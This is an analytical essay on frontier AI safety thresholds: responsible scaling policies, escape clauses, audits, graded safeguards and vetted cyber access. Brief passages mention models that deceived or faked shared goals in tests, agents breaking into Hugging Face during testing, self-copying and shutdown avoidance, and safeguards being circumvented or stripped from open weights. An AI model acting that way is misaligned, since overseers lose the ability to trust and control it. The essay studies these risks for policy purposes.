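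Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they grew more positive as they studied the reports and the roadmap. They still wanted firmer promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

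### The next threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research tested the second defence within months. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which the threshold applies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

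METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 accurately, and Anthropic published the first, which kept it below its own threshold. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The public wording was defensible, and one would expect a company with an incentive not to declare a trigger crossed to choose defensible wording that keeps it below the threshold.

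Anthropic became more forthcoming in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares. Its prospectus of 26 October warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, though it could probably have delayed doing so by pointing to its current models.

This fits the claim that companies are more honest about crossing a trigger when declaring it burdens them less, but the share sale is another possible explanation. American investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic, unusually, risked a penalty for saying too little. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

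On 30 November Anthropic went further than its policy required. It delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei described these steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

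Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward a company for caution, or read a delay as a sign that its next model is very powerful, a pause costs less than the table above assumes. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and a six-week delay is far shorter than the years of delay that Karnofsky feared. The episode still suggests that a leading company can afford a short delay without a promise from its rivals.

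### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a developer relax its commitments if others are not keeping similar ones. Anthropic's policy always had one, and it became broader. In the 2023 version, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The 2024 version applied whenever another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government.

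Under version 3.0, Anthropic in effect starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless.

This has some logic. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without protection, one company's filters may prevent only a tenth as much harm. The pessimist's L, the loss from a late trigger, then falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold for adding filters rises from 1 percent to 9 percent, even if the company counts everyone's losses.

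This reasoning causes trouble when every company follows it. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that its own filters would achieve almost nothing while the other four models have none. All five then release unprotected models, although each might have been willing to pay for filters if the others did too.

An escape clause makes a company's threshold depend on its least careful competitor. The company also makes the comparison itself, usually without being able to inspect the competitor's safeguards. Under the 2024 wording, it could act on a forecast that a competitor was about to cross the threshold.

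OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework makes the looser point that its measures will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

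Without public acknowledgement, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has moved a threshold or its model has not reached it. The template that METR and Karnofsky promoted in 2023 went further by requiring a developer that used the clause to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky has since lost faith in this requirement because he expects that such an announcement would alarm nobody in the current political climate.

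### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Google DeepMind's internal councils review its response when a model reaches a critical level. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

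None of these arrangements gives an outsider a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Directors are further from launch deadlines than the staff who run the tests, but they are still responsible for the company's finances. For now, OpenAI decides whether its own models have crossed its thresholds, although it said in June that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

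### What outside audits could change

An outside auditor doesn't pay for the safeguards. Suppose an audit makes it likely that a company's understatement will eventually come out, and that the company would then lose a further 60 through lawsuits and lost trust if its model proved dangerous. In the earlier example, the company's loss from a late trigger rises from 9.9 to 69.9, and its threshold for a pause falls from 67 percent to about 22 percent, close to society's 17 percent. The auditor needs the freedom to publish what it finds, but not the power to order a pause.

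METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, on different terms each time. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's first Risk Report, from February 2026, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Without this review, readers would have had only the company's account of the risk. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

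The October review of a different section, on misaligned models, was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. Still, a company with a veto can block a review that would embarrass it, which removes most of the penalty in the calculation above.

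METR had far more access for its November assessment of research acceleration, but Anthropic made heavy redactions. According to METR, the company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

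Auditors also have to be independent, and the field is small. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the nonprofits that could review the company, and could become major donors to them. METR helped invent this kind of policy. An auditor also can't remove the ambiguity in the evidence, as METR's divided view of the July models showed.

Version 3.0 required an outside review only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic had heavily redacted the report. Williams and Freund concluded that the company would otherwise be "grading its own homework". In the autumn Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could see test results before managers decided how to describe them, and could have asked in August why 1.97 counted as "not yet" two.

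One auditor working across several companies could also make escape clauses harder to abuse. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents inside the companies. An auditor with that kind of access could check whether a rival's safeguards are weaker before another company cites that weakness as a reason to lower its own.

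## Can graded or reversible safeguards make a wrong trigger cheaper?

Companies have less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold when crossing it costs them little. Cheaper safeguards also justify earlier action, no matter who estimates the danger. Under the cost rule, if a safeguard costs a tenth as much and works as well, the pessimist should act at a 0.1 percent chance of danger instead of 1 percent, and the optimist at about 1.1 percent instead of 10 percent. Neither has to change their mind about how bad a late trigger would be. Their thresholds are still about eleven times apart, but a false alarm wastes a tenth as much, so the optimist has less reason to resist the trigger.

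This holds only if the less burdensome safeguard works just as well. If it imposes a tenth of the burden and prevents a tenth of the harm, both thresholds stay the same.

A developer can reduce the harm from a wrong trigger by matching the severity of its response to the strength of the evidence. It can also prefer steps that it can reverse once it has better evidence.

### A ladder of responses

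| Step | Main cost | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a model to a government | Some staff time | A large training run |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Staff, computing and a short delay | Signs that the model is among the most capable |
| Outside audit | Sharing confidential information | Unclear results from the company's own tests |
| Filters | Computing and blocked questions | Tests that cannot rule the danger out |
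| Vetted access | Lost customers, and honest users kept out | Success on tasks close to the dangerous one, where filters cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Delayed release | Lost sales and later benefits | Probable danger, with a better safeguard due soon |
| Halt | The benefits of further development | Probable danger that no cheaper step would contain |

Reporting, testing and audits stop few attacks by themselves, but weak evidence is enough to justify them because they help people decide whether to take more burdensome steps. Those steps are justified only if the harm they prevent outweighs the burden, and each can prevent only the harm that less burdensome steps have missed.

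Suppose a disaster would cost 100, and filters cost 1 and prevent half of that loss. Filters are worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2 percent. A halt that cost 20 and prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile above 20 percent if the developer had no other option. With filters already running, the halt would prevent only the remaining half, so its threshold rises to 40 percent. A graded response therefore lets the developer act at a lower probability of disaster than a halt alone would justify, and wait for a higher probability before halting.

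The right order of safeguards also depends on the danger. Filters on public traffic would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during testing, so it made sense to pause some experiments well before the company had to decide how to release the model.

For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose a ladder based on what a model can do. The lowest step is triggered when a model completes all of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, on a fixed computing budget. The next step covers finding unknown software flaws without help, and the top step covers breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish.

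Anterola and colleagues want to prevent one lucky run from triggering the lowest step, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with Clopper-Pearson, the method they name, a single success always meets that condition. Kimi K3 completed one of ten attempts, which gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. Requiring 5 percent instead would take three successes in ten, but they rejected a fixed threshold because people would dispute the number. A trigger this sensitive is tolerable if the step it sets off imposes little burden.

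Audits can be graded too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for all advanced AI companies. They say the leading companies should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at the top two levels.

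### Computing power as a low rung

The easiest trigger to check is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on the model's abilities. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

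A developer knows a model's approximate training compute before training begins, which gives more notice than any test of the finished model. A model also can't lower its training compute by underperforming on purpose.

But training compute is a poor measure of danger. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the link between compute and ability changes as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model just above the European figure would match one that had once needed the American figure. Distillation weakens the link further, because it can give a small model abilities that its training compute would not suggest. The measure also produces false alarms, since a very large model may have little skill in biology or hacking.

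Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run can place a model under closer scrutiny, but a small one should not exempt it. Tests of dangerous abilities should govern the stricter steps. This fits the cost rule, because a crude measure is good enough to trigger a report that takes some staff time but far too crude to trigger a halt.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. They advise lawmakers to start from what a rule should achieve, and to let officials replace the measure itself as well as raise or lower the number. If officials could only raise a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the law would remain tied to compute even after compute had stopped indicating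 danger.

### Falling back to an older model

A filter does less harm to honest users if it sends their questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Fable 5's filters did this from its release in June 2026, and the harm fell as the substitute improved. The filters sent biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8 at first and to the newer Opus 5 by August, according to Anthropic. The substitute has to be safe enough to answer those questions, so the developer must recheck it at every upgrade.

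The early evidence that the filters worked was fairly good. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress on the company's hacking tests with the filters on, though the testers weren't trying to evade the filters. Outsiders offered rewards for finding weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly any forbidden request. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and within days of the release Amazon researchers had got around the filters for some tasks.

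Users still disliked the handoffs. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the handoffs. In September Anthropic changed the filters so that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

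Some false positives come from material the user never wrote. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the filters also check files, web results and stored memory, so a harmless question can trigger them because of what a document contains. Anthropic says it is starting to consider signs that an account is trustworthy, which would let it treat the same question differently depending on who asks.

### Vetted access

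Vetted access takes that idea further by checking people before they use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that secured important software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. When it expanded the scheme, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

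By early June more than 200 companies and governments had access. In October Anthropic merged its schemes into one with three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its public models still block most cybersecurity work.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and established researchers | Responding to attacks and analysing malicious software |
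| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attempts to break into systems |
| Specialized | A small group, which Anthropic vets with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids and flight controls, with the fewest restrictions |

OpenAI's scheme reaches individuals more readily. It expanded in April to thousands of people, whom the company can verify automatically, and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). People in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less and can search programs for flaws without their source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit this model for customers who do not want their requests recorded, because the company could not see what they were doing. Google also restricts a cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to trusted defenders, as The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and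 OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing's vetted partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the flaws are rated critical or high severity. The count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

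These numbers show that a restricted model can still be useful, but they don't measure how much safer anyone is, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Two days after announcing the new tiers, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

They also don't show whether vetting keeps attackers out. On its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says its identity checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anterola and colleagues estimate that, for a model with roughly Mythos Preview's hacking ability, keeping expected harm below $1 billion a year would require vetting to cut it to about 1.5 percent of what public access would cause. Their inputs are largely guesses, so the figure is useful mainly as a target for auditors. To compare a real scheme with it, auditors would need to know how often the checks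 admit the wrong people, how often thieves take over approved accounts, and how often approved users resell their access.

Vetting also gives AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A small hospital is unlikely to lobby for access, though it may need the help more than a large bank does.

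One remedy is to give people a model's results without letting them direct it. Since August, business customers have been able to have Claude Mythos 5 scan their own code and list flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. But the list still shows where the flaws are, which could help an attacker who had stolen a company's code.

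Biologists have waited longer for access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic planned in June to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology filters, and it has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program with looser settings. Biologists are harder to vet than security testers, who can show written permission to attack a particular system. An honest biology project may involve the same steps as a dishonest one, so vetting has to rely more on the person and the institution than on the request.

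### Has anyone stepped back down?

Being able to lift a safeguard early reduces the loss from a false alarm. Suppose keeping a safeguard in place for two years causes a loss of 1. If a review after six months reliably cleared harmless models, a false alarm would cause a loss of only 0.25, and the optimist's threshold would fall from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. If the review cleared only half of them, the average loss would be about 0.63 and the threshold 6.5 percent. The benefit depends on how reliably the review identifies harmless models.

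Anthropic reserved the right to lift ASL-3 from Claude Opus 4 but does not appear to have used it, and no leading developer appears to have publicly returned a model to a lower safety level. The laboratory trial with novices gave Anthropic some grounds to lift ASL-3, but the model was outdated by the time the results came out. Removing its cheap filters would have saved little and might have caused a public argument.

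Companies have instead kept the model's safety level the same and narrowed the safeguard, as Anthropic did with its biology and cybersecurity filters. This is easier to justify because the company only has to show that certain questions are harmless, not that the whole model is.

Governments have reversed bigger steps. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept them offline for 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), but the reversal was incomplete because Fable 5 came back with an extra filter. A new president ended the American reporting rule at 10^26 operations entirely, but nobody had to show that models above that threshold were harmless.

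### What a review clause would need

A promise to lift safeguards "if they prove unnecessary" does little, because such proof is rare. A useful clause would set a review date and specify the test result that would end the safeguard. It would also commit the company to start the test as soon as the trigger fires and run it on a current model. Otherwise, the evidence will always be about a model that customers no longer use.

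The clause also has to cover unclear results, which are the most likely outcome, judging by past cases. An unclear result favours optimists if the safeguard lapses unless renewed, and pessimists if it continues unless lifted. One compromise would let less burdensome safeguards continue by default and more burdensome ones lapse, though pessimists could fairly object that the more burdensome ones guard against the worst dangers.

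A safeguard's cost can sometimes determine whether the pessimist should keep it, too. In the earlier example, where only a tripling of novices' odds of success would be dangerous, the pessimist estimated a 1.5 percent chance of danger after the laboratory trial. That is high enough to keep a safeguard that costs 1, for which the threshold is 1 percent, but not one that costs 2, for which the threshold is about 2 percent.

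European law already includes a reversible safeguard. If the European Commission designates a model as posing a systemic risk, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the designation stays in force in the meantime.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit finding state the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true, for example when the company changes the model. Developers could apply the same rule to their own decisions that a model is safe. Better tools can make a cleared model dangerous months later, so a clearance needs an expiry date at least as much as a safeguard does.

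### Where ladders fail

Some steps, such as publishing a set of model weights, cannot be taken partway, though a developer can approach publication gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Removing the safeguards from a published model is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

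Protection against states is also hard to build in stages, because a half-finished defence may not stop the best intelligence services at all. Staging therefore saves little, and because the work takes years, waiting for stronger evidence before starting may leave no time to finish.

Pessimists worry more broadly that companies will never move up the ladder to stricter safeguards. The earlier example partly supports them, because running filters raised the threshold for a halt from 20 to 40 percent. A company can always argue that the current step is working or that it needs one more round of tests, and both arguments will often be reasonable. The estimate that filters prevent half the harm also comes from the company that would have to halt. Developers did take expensive steps in 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic delayed its next model. But OpenAI had just had a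 serious incident, and Anthropic presented its delay as voluntary, so neither case shows that a company will move to a stricter step because its rules require it.

Optimists have the opposite worry, that temporary measures will become permanent. Anthropic first restricted access to its strongest models as a stopgap, and in June it still hoped to offer their full abilities to everyone eventually. By October it had built a permanent scheme that also covers future models, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offered the newest one only to vetted organisations. The restriction may have lasted because the danger did, since these models have become better at hacking. But some companies now also benefit from it. Axios notes that selective access lets AI companies make money from abilities they consider too risky to sell openly, and the security firms inside the scheme have an advantage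 over those outside it. An expiry date would at least make these companies defend the restriction in public again.

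## Is there a threshold that optimists and pessimists would both accept?

Small, reversible steps reduce the damage from a wrong trigger, but optimists and pessimists still have to agree on when each step begins. Each camp has reason to accept a threshold if it expects to do better with it than with no shared rule, even if it would prefer a different one. A workable threshold therefore exists if at least one option meets that condition for both camps.

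### Two negotiations over the same trigger

Suppose the pessimist and optimist from the earlier example are negotiating a trigger for filters that would bind every developer. The pessimist puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5 percent and thinks a late trigger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The optimist puts the chance at 0.5 percent and thinks a late trigger is nine times as bad. They can choose among five placements for the trigger. Earlier placements catch more dangerous models in time but also flag more harmless ones. Testing a model is 0.002 times as bad as a false alarm, wherever the trigger is placed.

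| Placement | Dangerous models caught in time | Harmless models flagged | Pessimist's expected loss | Optimist's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | 99% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.500 |
| Early | 95% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.203 |
| Middle | 90% | 4% | 0.54 | 0.046 |
| Late | 50% | 1% | 2.49 | 0.034 |
| Very late | 20% | 0.1% | 3.96 | 0.039 |
| No rule and no filters | 0% | 0% | 4.95 | 0.045 |

At the middle placement, the pessimist expects to lose 0.495 from dangerous models that the trigger misses (5 percent × 10 percent × 99), 0.038 from false alarms (95 percent × 4 percent × 1) and 0.002 from testing. The pessimist prefers the early placement, and the optimist prefers the late one. Whether they can agree depends on what each expects to happen if the talks fail.

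In the first negotiation, the pessimist expects that nobody will use filters without a deal, so any placement is an improvement. The optimist sees a 1 percent chance that, without a rule, an incident will panic politicians into a ban that causes a loss of 20, and thinks a rule would prevent this. This risk raises the optimist's expected loss without a deal from 0.045 to 0.245, so the optimist accepts every placement except the very early one. That leaves four placements that both would accept.

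In the second negotiation, the optimist no longer worries about a ban, so the optimist's loss from having no deal is back to 0.045. The middle placement is worse than that by about 0.001, so the optimist accepts only the two later ones. The pessimist thinks that holding out has a 60 percent chance of winning a law with the early placement, which reduces the loss from having no deal from 4.95 to 2.24. The late placement, at 2.49, is now worse for the pessimist than holding out, so no placement satisfies both.

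Both sides hold the same opinions of AI in the two negotiations, and only their expectations about politics differ. The optimist will accept the early placement if the chance of a ban is above about 0.8 percent, and the pessimist will refuse the late one if the chance of winning a stricter law is above about 55 percent. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in could make a deal more likely by frightening the optimist into accepting one, or less likely by convincing the pessimist that a better one is coming.

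A slightly better test would also restore the overlap between the thresholds that the optimist and the pessimist accept. If the middle placement flagged 3 percent of harmless models instead of 4, the optimist's loss at that placement would fall to 0.036, and both would accept it even in the second negotiation.

### Do they agree on the "then"?

In proposing his compromise, Karnofsky assumed that optimists and pessimists disagree about whether a capability will appear but agree about what to do if it does. In late 2024 the AI policy newsletter Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic". If dangerous capabilities never appear, it argued, the tripwires never trip and development continues. Unless they do appear, companies only have to write a plan and test their models.

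*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives some support to the idea that optimists and pessimists could accept the same threshold. It uses an algorithm to extract the arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast about human extinction, jobs and personal relationships. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their accounts of cause and effect, and much less in their moral values. People who share values should find it easier to agree on a conditional promise. But what they will promise also depends on their forecasts of the size of the harm and of how rivals will behave.

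If a test proved beyond doubt that a model was dangerous, the optimist and the pessimist would both want filters, which cost 1, but they would disagree about a halt, which costs 20. The optimist puts the whole harm at about 10 and would refuse to halt, while the pessimist puts it at about 100 and would insist on halting. They would agree to apply a safeguard only if it cost less than the harm the optimist expects.

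The next difficulty is deciding who has to prove what in the grey zone. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that up to three others might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. The mathematics that CSET recommends calls these numbers belief and plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

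Suppose a rule requires safeguards when the chance of danger passes 50 percent. An optimist who reads "chance" as belief would not require them for this model, since 1/6 is about 17 percent. A pessimist who reads it as plausibility would, since 4/6 is about 67 percent. They disagree even though they have the same evidence and the same threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI used something close to the plausibility reading for biology in 2025, when they acted because they could not rule the danger out. Transformer described a version nearer to belief, in which "no rules kick in until we have evidence that they should". Anyone drafting a shared threshold has to choose between the two readings, and that choice may matter more than the percentage.

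The third difficulty is that some developers may ignore the rule. Suppose that, as a result, the signatories' filters prevent only a tenth of the harm they would otherwise prevent. If no ban is in prospect, the optimist then loses by joining at any of the five placements. To accept even the very late one, the optimist would need the filters to be at least a third as effective as they would be if every developer followed the rule. The pessimist still gains a little from filters at every placement. But a halt that caused a loss of 20 and prevented only a tenth of a harm of 100 would be a net loss even for a pessimist who was certain of the danger.

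### One line for two jobs

Karnofsky takes a similar view of halts. In February 2026 he wrote that he had never seen these policies as a way to get careful companies to slow down when others would not, though he could imagine cases where one company should pause alone. He did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he believed some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

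He did give up the idea of a single line. In 2023 he and METR had pictured a developer reaching a point where its models were plainly too dangerous, and then urging governments to restrain everyone. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect one line that would come early enough for a company to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade other people. His example was the long uncertainty over Anthropic's biological-weapons trigger.

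In the earlier cost-rule example, the pessimist needed a likelihood ratio of about 0.19 before acting, and the optimist needed about 22. A threshold low enough to protect by the pessimist's standard will therefore trigger on evidence the optimist finds too weak, while one that convinces the optimist will trigger long after the pessimist thinks the danger began. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time between these two points.

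His answer was to stop using one threshold for both purposes, which is why Anthropic's rewritten policy separates its advice to the industry from the company's own goals. He accepts that no voluntary policy of this kind can keep the risk low by itself.

Karnofsky's change of mind may be the most informative in the debate, because he helped design the original idea and then tried to make it work inside a company. But his evidence comes mostly from biology, where tests need people working in labs and take months. For hacking, the British government's confirmation came less than four months after OpenAI's August warning. A single threshold may be more workable where outsiders can run a decisive test quickly.

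### What the pessimists say is missing

Some pessimists never accepted that the policies were a compromise. When Karnofsky described them in 2023 as a good compromise with people who disagreed with him, critics pointed out that everyone he listed was less worried than he was, so the compromise left out people who wanted more caution. Karnofsky replied that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution, because agreement with them was the most likely route to progress given the politics of the time.

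The same critics thought the policies skipped the first step of ordinary risk management, deciding how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Without a number like that, the public can't tell from a capability threshold how much risk it is accepting. The critics said that calling the policy "responsible" would mislead people if a model at some safety level carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. They proposed asking forecasters and risk experts for specific estimates, such as the yearly chance that a particular state steals a model and the chance that the stolen copy then leaks.

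They also disagreed about who has the burden of proof. In a mature safety industry, an engineer who doesn't know whether a plant is safe has failed to make the case for running it. By that standard, a result in the grey zone is a reason to stop. Optimists find this hard to accept because nobody could have met the standard for any large model so far, including the ones that now look harmless.

Some pessimists have more recently complained that the world has already gone past earlier triggers. They ask people to imagine the commitments they would have written in 2020. One would surely have been to pause if AI systems appeared to deceive, or pretended to share their makers' goals. Models have since done so in tests. These pessimists want companies to honour such commitments as though they had made them, and to pause until safety researchers agree on a remedy.

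The argument shows how easily people can get used to a warning sign once it arrives, but it is a weaker guide to where the line belongs. People writing in 2020 would have been guessing which abilities mattered, and some of their guesses would have been wrong. Anthropic, for example, set a trigger in 2023 for models that could copy themselves and later decided that the ability did not justify ASL-3. The pessimists can fairly answer that the company facing the expense made that decision.

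Doubts like these shrink the overlap. Suppose the pessimist in the second negotiation expects companies to honour a voluntary rule only half the time. The pessimist's expected loss at the middle placement rises from 0.54 to 2.74, more than the 2.24 from holding out for an enforceable law. The pessimist would then reject all five placements, including the early one. Outside audits might therefore help the two sides agree more than moving the threshold would.

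### People who would watch something else

The optimists in these examples want the trigger later, but some of the best-known sceptics of imminent superintelligence think ability is the wrong thing to watch. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so institutions between the laboratory and the public have many chances to shape what happens. They worry less about how fast abilities improve and recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and respond to harms that nobody predicted.

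The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress, thinks those chances will not last. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough that present estimates of its limits no longer apply. If that is right, institutions will have little time to respond after deployment, and a threshold based on an AI's abilities during development may be the last useful one.

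*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a position that fits neither camp. The paper sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and clinical trials. In the paper's view, many AI company leaders take only the first seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's progress. People who defend existing institutions as they are take only the second seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and announce a research organisation, STABL, to develop that view.

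They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work after a capability has spread. They are therefore likely to doubt the value of a trigger that mainly restricts one company's model for a few months. But they also want early warning of AI that automates AI research. They plan to test agents regularly on long, open-ended research projects, and in their first attempt expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. A threshold that triggered public notice and defensive work would suit them better than one that triggered a halt, and pessimists would have reason to want the notice too.

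### Eight weeks of argument

If argument and evidence brought optimists' and pessimists' forecasts together, the range of thresholds both accept would grow without any bargaining. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, reports a test of whether forecasts do converge. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks in spring 2023 they read, talked on video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

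| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI becomes the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups barely changed their forecasts, although each could summarise the other's arguments well. At the end, their odds of catastrophe still differed by a factor of about 200, compared with about ten for the invented pessimist and optimist in the examples here. The forecasts cover the whole century rather than a single model, so they shouldn't be used directly in the cost rule, but they do suggest that the gap in the examples is modest.

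One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. But the sceptics, who gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, said real demonstrations would move them, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without such abilities appearing. Capability tests are therefore a sensible basis for a shared rule, even though no single result is likely to produce a shared forecast.

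The two groups were small, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended many of the worried participants. The exercise also took place before most of the tests and incidents that companies now argue over. The biosecurity forecasters who saw the results of the laboratory trial with novices moved closer together than these two groups did, perhaps because they had new data as well as one another's opinions.

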